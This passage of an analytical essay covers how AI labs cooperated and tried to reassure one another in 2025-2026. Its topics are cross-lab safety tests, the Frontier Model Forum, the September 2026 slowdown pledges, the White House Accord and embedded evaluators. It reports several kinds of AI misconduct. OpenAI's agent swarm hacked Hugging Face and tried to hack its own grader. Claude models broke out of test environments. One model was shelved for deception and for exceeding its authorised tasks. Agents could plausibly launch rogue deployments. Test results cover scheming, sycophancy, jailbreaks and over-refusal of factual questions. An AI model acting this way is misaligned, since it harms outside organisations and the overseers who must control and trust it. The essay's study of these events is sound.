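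The practices that have spread most clearly are documents and safeguards that a lab can adopt while it keeps building. Anthropic found its ASL-3 protections manageable without help from anyone else. Keeping the promise to pause would have been a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic, which did most to popularise that promise, withdrew it before any competitor had tested it. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei still defends the race to the top, but he also proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

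## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, and labs share warnings

Under a safety policy, each lab judges its own models, and competitors mostly have to trust its results. In June and July 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

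### What the tests found

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's public API, the interface paying developers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards external to the models that would have interfered with the tests. They put the models in difficult, artificial situations to see what the models might attempt, and did not try to estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

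OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they could not search the web, up to 70 percent of the time in some tests. On questions about real people, the Claude models refused nearly ten times as often as o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more things up. On another set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess.

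The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each to see whether models would scheme. One task gave the model a test script to tidy up and the information that its research funding depended on a low score, and OpenAI checked whether the model would plant bugs. The two companies' models had almost the same average results.

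Anthropic focused more on misuse and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lists the results. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model was sometimes sycophantic, and some, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, came to endorse simulated users' delusions. The o3 model wrongly refused in about 4 percent of the most extreme scenarios, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1 percent.

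These figures don't give a reliable ranking of the two labs. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and most of its tests used a text format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

Each company published results that favoured its competitor. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI checked the jailbreak results by hand and concluded that most of its reasoning models' apparent advantage over Claude came from errors in its automatic grading. Few readers would have known about those errors if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

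### A small step, and a second one that failed

The exercise resembled the small, reciprocated concessions that Osgood recommended to the superpowers. Neither lab risked much, because the other could already buy access to the same models. The two tested in parallel and published together, so neither had to go first and trust the other to follow. Because the results were public, anyone could see that both labs had done what they agreed to do.

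The exercise was also a weak signal because, as in Kydd's model, cooperation reveals little about a player's intentions when the stakes are this small. A greedy lab would have been glad to join for the publicity and the free expert testing. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's explanation that no single research team can explore all the useful test ideas, which is a reason to compare notes with a rival whether or not one trusts it. A bad result could have been embarrassing, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out and could reply that the new model was less sycophantic and harder to misuse.

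Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. *Wired* had reported at the start of August that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude for coding, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies still published their reports, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its own. But a lab that needs a competitor's permission to test the competitor's models can lose that permission over something unrelated to safety.

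The two companies later came close to a broader arrangement, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese-language summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms they and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

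Ehsan, who writes for an investors' website and relied on a summary of the reporting, suggests two obstacles, though nobody has confirmed that either one ended the talks. The first is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. A tester who can send a model thousands of questions could use the answers to train a copy. The second is liability. Elon Musk, who floated a similar plan for labs to test one another, said a lab's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Ehsan argues that a lab that joins such a scheme creates written evidence against itself, which a lab that stays out avoids, so only a rule that binds every lab would last.

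The legal risk would also make joining a better signal of a lab's intentions. A lab that planned to release dangerous models regardless would be foolish to invite a competitor to warn it in writing first. Agreeing to tests before release would therefore give rivals evidence that a lab had no such plan, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic got from the other in 2025.

Labs can do some of this testing without a deal. Anthropic published its test materials for others to use, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, a later open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. But without a competitor's help, a lab has to test that competitor's model with whatever safeguards are switched on.

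### What a released model doesn't reveal

To decide whether it is safe to slow down, a lab needs to know what its rivals are building now. Tests of released models don't provide that information, because they begin only after the monitoring lag is over. While Anthropic was testing GPT-4o and o3 in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5. If the two labs had promised each other to slow down that summer, Anthropic could not have learned from the tests that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

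Testing unreleased models would shorten the lag, but a test shows only how a model responds to questions. A competitor still wouldn't know how much computing power the lab has set aside for its next training run, or whether the lab has a stronger model that it didn't submit. Finding that out would require continuing access to the lab's staff and internal work, which no lab is likely to allow. Letting a competitor see too much is also risky, since news of a narrow lead can intensify a race.

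### The Frontier Model Forum

A larger group of labs cooperates less publicly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but in June 2026 the six members did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information with one another. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The last column of this table is an assessment of what a competitor could learn from each kind.

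| Kind of information | Examples | What it could reveal about the sender's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Little |
| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | Little |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own | Possibly a great deal |

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or their tests for dangerous abilities. This restriction works well for a jailbreak, which is little help in building a stronger model. It would work less well if a lab disclosed that an unreleased model had become much better at hacking. Competitors would then know they were behind, and nobody could tell whether that knowledge had affected their plans.

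The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared information of all three kinds. Its specific examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and none was a warning about a new model's abilities. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) added that the shared information had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. It gave no figures and named no firm, so an outsider can't tell how much the members share or which share the most.

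The members may not know either. A lab that keeps its discoveries to itself is hard to catch, because the others don't know what it has discovered. The Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if firms fear competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties or legal liability.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most to protect AI systems. The group ranked better sharing of information and incidents second, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper notes that labs face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

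### Cooperation against copying

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about Chinese firms distilling their models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An ordinary business customer might easily reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so one lab may struggle to spot the copying from its own records. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying.

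A simple game shows why sharing warnings was easier to agree on than a slowdown. Suppose a warning about a copier is worth 3 to the lab that receives it. It is also worth 2 to the sender, because a cheap copy of either lab's model would take customers from both, but sending it lowers the sender's payoff by 1. The payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first.

| Warning about a copier | Lab B warns | Lab B stays silent |
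|---|---|---|
| **Lab A warns** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Lab A gains 1 by sending its warning, whatever Lab B does, so it doesn't need to trust Lab B. If the sender gained nothing from its rival's protection, it would lose 1 by sending the warning, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Warnings about jailbreaks probably fall between these cases. They mainly help the recipient, but a disaster at one lab could bring public anger and new regulation to all the labs.

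Slowing down is different from sharing warnings because a lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the rival it fears. A warning about a suspicious account reveals almost nothing about the sender's plans, whereas an agreement on pace is hard to check without revealing them. An agreement on pace may also raise more legal doubt, though even sharing security information raises antitrust questions. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

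The labs' cooperation against copying doesn't show whether fear or gain is driving them, because both a security seeker and a greedy actor would want to stop it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. Meserole, who directs the Forum, stressed the danger to the public. Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and criminals can use the copy if whoever made it releases it openly.

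If the labs succeed, slowing down may become a little less risky for them, because outsiders couldn't use their models to catch up during a pause. That would raise S, the payoff from holding back alone. But OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google, which can build frontier models without copying anyone. Fear of copying could also make the leading labs reluctant to let competitors test their models, which would make it harder for the labs to reassure one another.

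The same three labs now also plan to set standards for their own conduct. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised reports that they hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, modelled on the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. The body's standards would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. The reports mentioned no limit on how fast members develop new models, and the labs had not yet decided how the body could penalise members that broke the rules.

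## The pledges of September 2026 to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four labs that had feuded for years said publicly, within nine hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. The labs had previously tested one another's released models and shared warnings, but this cooperation had not required any of them to build more slowly.

### The Hugging Face attack

The pledges followed an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance, and that some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage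 was minimal.

Other labs besides OpenAI had this problem. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

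Unlike reassurance, an accident like this attack can give labs evidence about the danger itself. Every lab could see the attack, and it may sway a lab that had thought the danger too small to justify slowing down.

It also gave OpenAI's rivals a reason to trust OpenAI less. The *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (noted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

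Lab employees, meanwhile, were signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatories by September. The statement made it a little harder for any lab to endorse pacing and then ignore it, because its chief executive would be breaking the promise in front of staff who had endorsed the same idea and could leave for a competitor.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. He had thought that the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous models would behave. Two things changed his mind. The first was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in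 damage. The second was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement makes a slowdown more urgent but also harder for any one lab to begin. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the trust threshold was 0.67. If greater danger takes 1 off every outcome in which at least one lab races, the threshold falls to 0.50. But if the best model speeds up work on the next one, a lab that holds back alone falls further behind. Taking another 1 off that lab's payoff raises the threshold to 0.60.

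Amodei did not propose a halt. By pacing he meant that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a continuing view of its models, its training processes and its safety practices.
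2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. This was a sensible place to start, because an agreement to pace holds only if cheating can be detected quickly. It was also better evidence of good faith than the rest of the essay, since a lab that planned to race in secret would be foolish to let outsiders watch it train models, while an honest lab mainly risks embarrassment and leaks. But the first step doesn't slow development. The second would, and Anthropic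 put it off until others had agreed to it.

### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when other lab leaders responded to the essay. Musk quoted it an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Musk's reply surprised people most, because he had signed the open letter of March 2023 but had pointedly stayed out of the industry's later calls to slow down.

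OpenAI confirmed that it had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks before the agreement. In January, Hassabis and Amodei had both said that they would favour a pause if everyone joined. The talks may have been more useful than the public statements, since people who negotiate for weeks can learn what the other side would accept and what worries it.

The statements themselves were what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that a speaker can make them just as easily whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still help players who want the same outcome to settle on it, but the stag hunt gives a lab a reason to lie. A lab that has already decided to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too. Like an honest lab, it therefore wants its rival to believe in the slowdown, so both kinds of lab will endorse it.

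The leaders also had a political reason to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen, a conclusion that a company that cared only about profit could also have reached.

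The leaders also hadn't said how much they would slow down. Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. He is probably right, but that means an outsider who sees a lab release one strong model after another can't tell whether the lab has broken its pledge.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later the companies signed something more specific. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries the signatures of President Trump and six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.)

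According to Mascellino's account, the Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
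3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

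None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. The Accord comes closest to the first of Amodei's three steps, but an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside it. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) found it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

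Signing required very little of the companies. The larger labs already had safety teams and published policies, and a company that resented the other commitments could sign and do the minimum. Even an insincere firm would have wanted to sign, because staying out would have made it the obvious target if Congress acted. Still, the Accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not been part of the nine hours on 12 September. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

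The companies gave no dates in September. In mid-October a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company is to do.

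| What each company should do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying | January 2027 |

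Rivals can check whether a company keeps some of these pledges. They will know by January whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have to explain why. But the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The minimum standards are internal, so the six companies could all meet the January deadline with different standards.

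Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies have not defined the "critical areas" their controls should cover, and that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. Using the Forum could help produce a common standard, although SpaceXAI and Nvidia were not members in June. By early December the companies had agreed on a schedule for oversight, but they still had no joint standard for what counts as acceptable or how fast any of them may develop AI.

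### A shelved model and a postponed listing

How the labs handled their own models and money is better evidence of their intentions. OpenAI took the most expensive step in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model it had judged safe to release at the start of the month. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

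OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so withholding it meant giving up revenue and letting competitors look stronger for a while. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, which limited the loss to perhaps a month or two of sales. An insincere firm might have done the same, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another break-in so soon after Hugging Face would have brought lawsuits and perhaps legislation. The decision shows that OpenAI would accept a loss to avoid releasing a bad model, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a good one because the whole field was moving too fast.

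An example with invented numbers illustrates how far such an act should move a rival's opinion. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI is a security seeker, and that a security seeker would have shelved the model with 90 percent probability and a greedy lab with 60 percent. The news should raise Anthropic's estimate from 0.50 to 0.60, still short of the 0.67 it needs in the original stag hunt. A second act of equal strength would raise it to 0.69, if the two were independent. A greedy lab would have endorsed Amodei's essay almost as readily as a security seeker, so an endorsement alone would raise the estimate only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

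A lab that withholds its strongest system for safety reasons also lengthens the monitoring lag. Its researchers can still use the system to build the next one, so a rival that sees no new release can't tell whether the lab has slowed down or is working faster in private.

OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company doesn't have to explain missed quarterly targets to public shareholders, so the delay could make it easier for OpenAI to slow down later.

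The delay did not leave OpenAI short of money, however. Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 2 percent of the company. The delay mainly hurt employees and early investors who had hoped to sell their shares. A company that had just disclosed a serious break-in might have had reason to postpone its listing anyway, so an insincere firm could easily have made the same choice and presented it as caution.

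Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. Its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can be sued for omitting a known danger from a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic fears its technology. The listing will give Anthropic more money to build with and more investors who expect growth. But *Fortune* reported in October that a trust elects most of the board and that the founders keep a majority of the vote on almost everything else, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The founders could therefore probably slow development without losing their jobs.

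In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The clearest example is its refusal to drop its safeguards for the Pentagon, months before the pledges. Amodei also set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would pace frontier development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun taking steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

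By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had kept its only unconditional promise in the first essay. The rest of the voluntary programme is easier to abandon, because Anthropic can stop taking the steps without breaking a rule until it formalises them. Its competitors also remember that in February it withdrew its promise to pause.

All the labs kept releasing products. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI used its annual developer conference to launch a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't contradict pacing as Amodei defined it, and some may have come more slowly than they otherwise would have. OpenAI said in November that its stricter safety requirements were delaying releases. But a rival would have seen little sign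 of a slowdown, and seeing one is what should lead a security seeker to slow down too.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the limits would change over time, and that a lab would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

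The last statement is cheap talk, since nobody can hold them to it until it is too late to matter. The limits resemble the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, below which firms run no risk. Unlike the September endorsements, they also set a point at which a lab would have to stop and others could say if it hadn't. To apply the limits, the labs would need a shared measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic soon disputed whether it was a good measure.

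Limits of this kind can hurt the leading lab most, depending on how they are lifted. Suppose the leader reaches a limit three months before its rival, and each lab needs six months to show that its safeguards are adequate. If the limit rises for everyone at once, the rival reaches it while the leader is still waiting, and the lead disappears. If each lab is approved separately, the leader gets through first and keeps its three-month lead. A greedy lab would therefore want separate approval when it was ahead and a common wait when it was behind. If a lab supported a common wait while it was ahead, that would be good evidence that it feared the technology more than it wanted to win.

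The proposal doesn't yet show that OpenAI is a security seeker, because the company offered to accept limits if others accept them too. A security seeker could reasonably make that offer, but so could a company that expected the talks to fail. Rivals would learn more from the terms OpenAI accepted, especially on who decides whether its safeguards are adequate, a decision that OpenAI's own policy gives to its leadership.

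### The dare to go first

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by pacing themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the day had been "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

A lab that took the dare and slowed down alone would show that it was not in the race purely for profit, but refusing would not prove that a lab was greedy. It might be a security seeker that expected its rivals to keep going, like an honest hunter in the stag hunt who goes after the rabbit because he doubts the others.

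Still, the labs' reluctance is harder to excuse when they are close together. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, even a leader that cares only about profit needs little trust to slow down when its lead is small. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models roughly tied on its index of benchmarks. Either lab could have announced a short slowdown to see whether the other followed. But the example assumes that each firm can see the other's speed, and in 2026 neither could. Google and SpaceXAI were also in the race, and either might have caused a slowdown to fail even if OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined it.

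A lab could also have made a conditional offer, such as a promise to cut its largest training runs for three months if its competitors did the same and let evaluators confirm it. If the others refused, the lab would have given up almost nothing and learned something from their refusal. There was already a dispute over whether antitrust law permits such an exchange between competitors.

Sacks didn't press the point. When the labs signed the Accord, which does not call for any slowdown, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

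### Self-interest and capture

The political scientist Dave Karpf objected more generally that companies cannot police their own self-interest. A company that gains from building quickly will always find a reason to think its safeguards are good enough, and a voluntary pledge lets it make that judgement itself. Under the Accord, for example, each company hires its own auditor, sets its own minimum standards and has its own board review the results.

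Companies may also be prudent out of self-interest. Huang, sitting beside Trump at the signing, said that "safety is how trust is earned", and companies that sell agents to banks and hospitals lose business when the agents misbehave. This incentive probably works for dangers that customers notice, but it works badly for a small chance of a catastrophe whose victims would mostly be people other than customers.

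A better answer relies on the self-interest of rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a strong incentive to expose the other for breaking a pledge to slow development. The labs could police one another if each could see enough of what the others were doing. So what evaluators are allowed to publish matters more than how many layers of control a company has, because competitors can't act on findings that an auditor reports only to the company's board.

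Critics who allege regulatory capture say that established companies seek rules that protect them from competition. A large lab can afford auditors and risk assessments that would bankrupt a small one, and a limit on the rate of progress could keep today's leading firms in the lead. Amodei's first essay gives these critics some support, because he writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

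Amodei could reply that no lab would agree to a plan that put it out of business, so a realistic proposal must leave the leaders' positions roughly intact. He could also point out that his call for compulsory evaluators concerned frontier companies, which are few and rich. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the charge is false, because a sincere lab and a self-serving one would draft similar rules. The details of the rules could help tell them apart. A self-serving lab would want requirements that are expensive to meet at first and easy to meet afterwards. It would have little reason to ask for a speed limit that binds the leader hardest, unless it expected to be behind.

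Capture may also be worth tolerating if the rules slow a dangerous race, since the public could be better off even though the incumbents gain. Part of the aim is for the industry to produce less and improve more slowly, which is what economists usually worry about when an industry is protected.

### Developers outside any pact

No agreement between American companies binds Chinese ones, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of heart in China. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes allows. If they slow by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

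Under his limit, American labs can delay their progress by no more than the lead they started with, however gently they slow down. Suppose they are three months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead is gone after six months, and the American labs have reached that point three months later than they would have at full speed. If they cut their speed by a quarter, the lead lasts a year, but the delay is still three months.

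Estimates of that lead vary. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models at the start of December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer. But Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two", and on these figures the lead is long enough for only part of that.

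Chinese labs might slow down too, however, because some of their progress comes from frontier labs' published research and from the copying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have complained about. If half of their progress comes from these sources, Chinese labs would slow by a quarter when American labs halve their speed. A three-month American lead would then last a year, in which American labs could delay their own progress by six months. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, would make the lead last longer by slowing China directly, though they may also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

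A slowdown of even a few months could be useful if the labs used the time well. The American labs' lead over China limits how long they could slow down, but it isn't a reason not to try, since much of their haste comes from competing with one another. A lab that rushes a release to beat a domestic competitor by a week gains nothing against China.

Amodei's claim also assumes that China would race regardless. If Chinese leaders instead see the race as the stag hunt that Katzke and Futerman describe, the limit depends less on the length of the American lead than on what the two governments can verify about each other. If they don't, they will keep racing whatever reassurance American companies offer, like the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model that never stops.

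The American and Chinese governments took a first step in September, when the White House announced a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents during a visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed the hotline. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported soon afterwards that Trump had turned down calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, just as he announced the Accord with the American companies.

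## Outside evaluators inside the labs, and the dispute over what to measure

Labs that slow down have trouble proving it. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. Neither company could confirm the other's account by looking at its products, because both kept releasing models that autumn. Both have since agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, and each has published a measure of its own progress.

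### Internal models and public ones

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR therefore had an unusually broad view of unreleased systems, which a competitor could not have gotten by buying a subscription.

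METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have made it very hard to shut down. The danger can therefore begin during the monitoring lag, well before a release.

Rivals can learn less from the published report than METR's access might suggest. The report doesn't quantify the gap between internal and public models, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw partway through without public disclosure. The report came out in May, two months after the period it assessed.

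Testing a model just before release isn't enough. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for dangerous behaviour, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator needs to know whether the company's monitors cover every place where its staff use the model.

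### Anthropic's scheme

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to nearly the same internal tools and systems that its own risk assessment team uses, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It also gave them hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

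METR's findings about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research show why a rival would want someone inside. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant but less than double. It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

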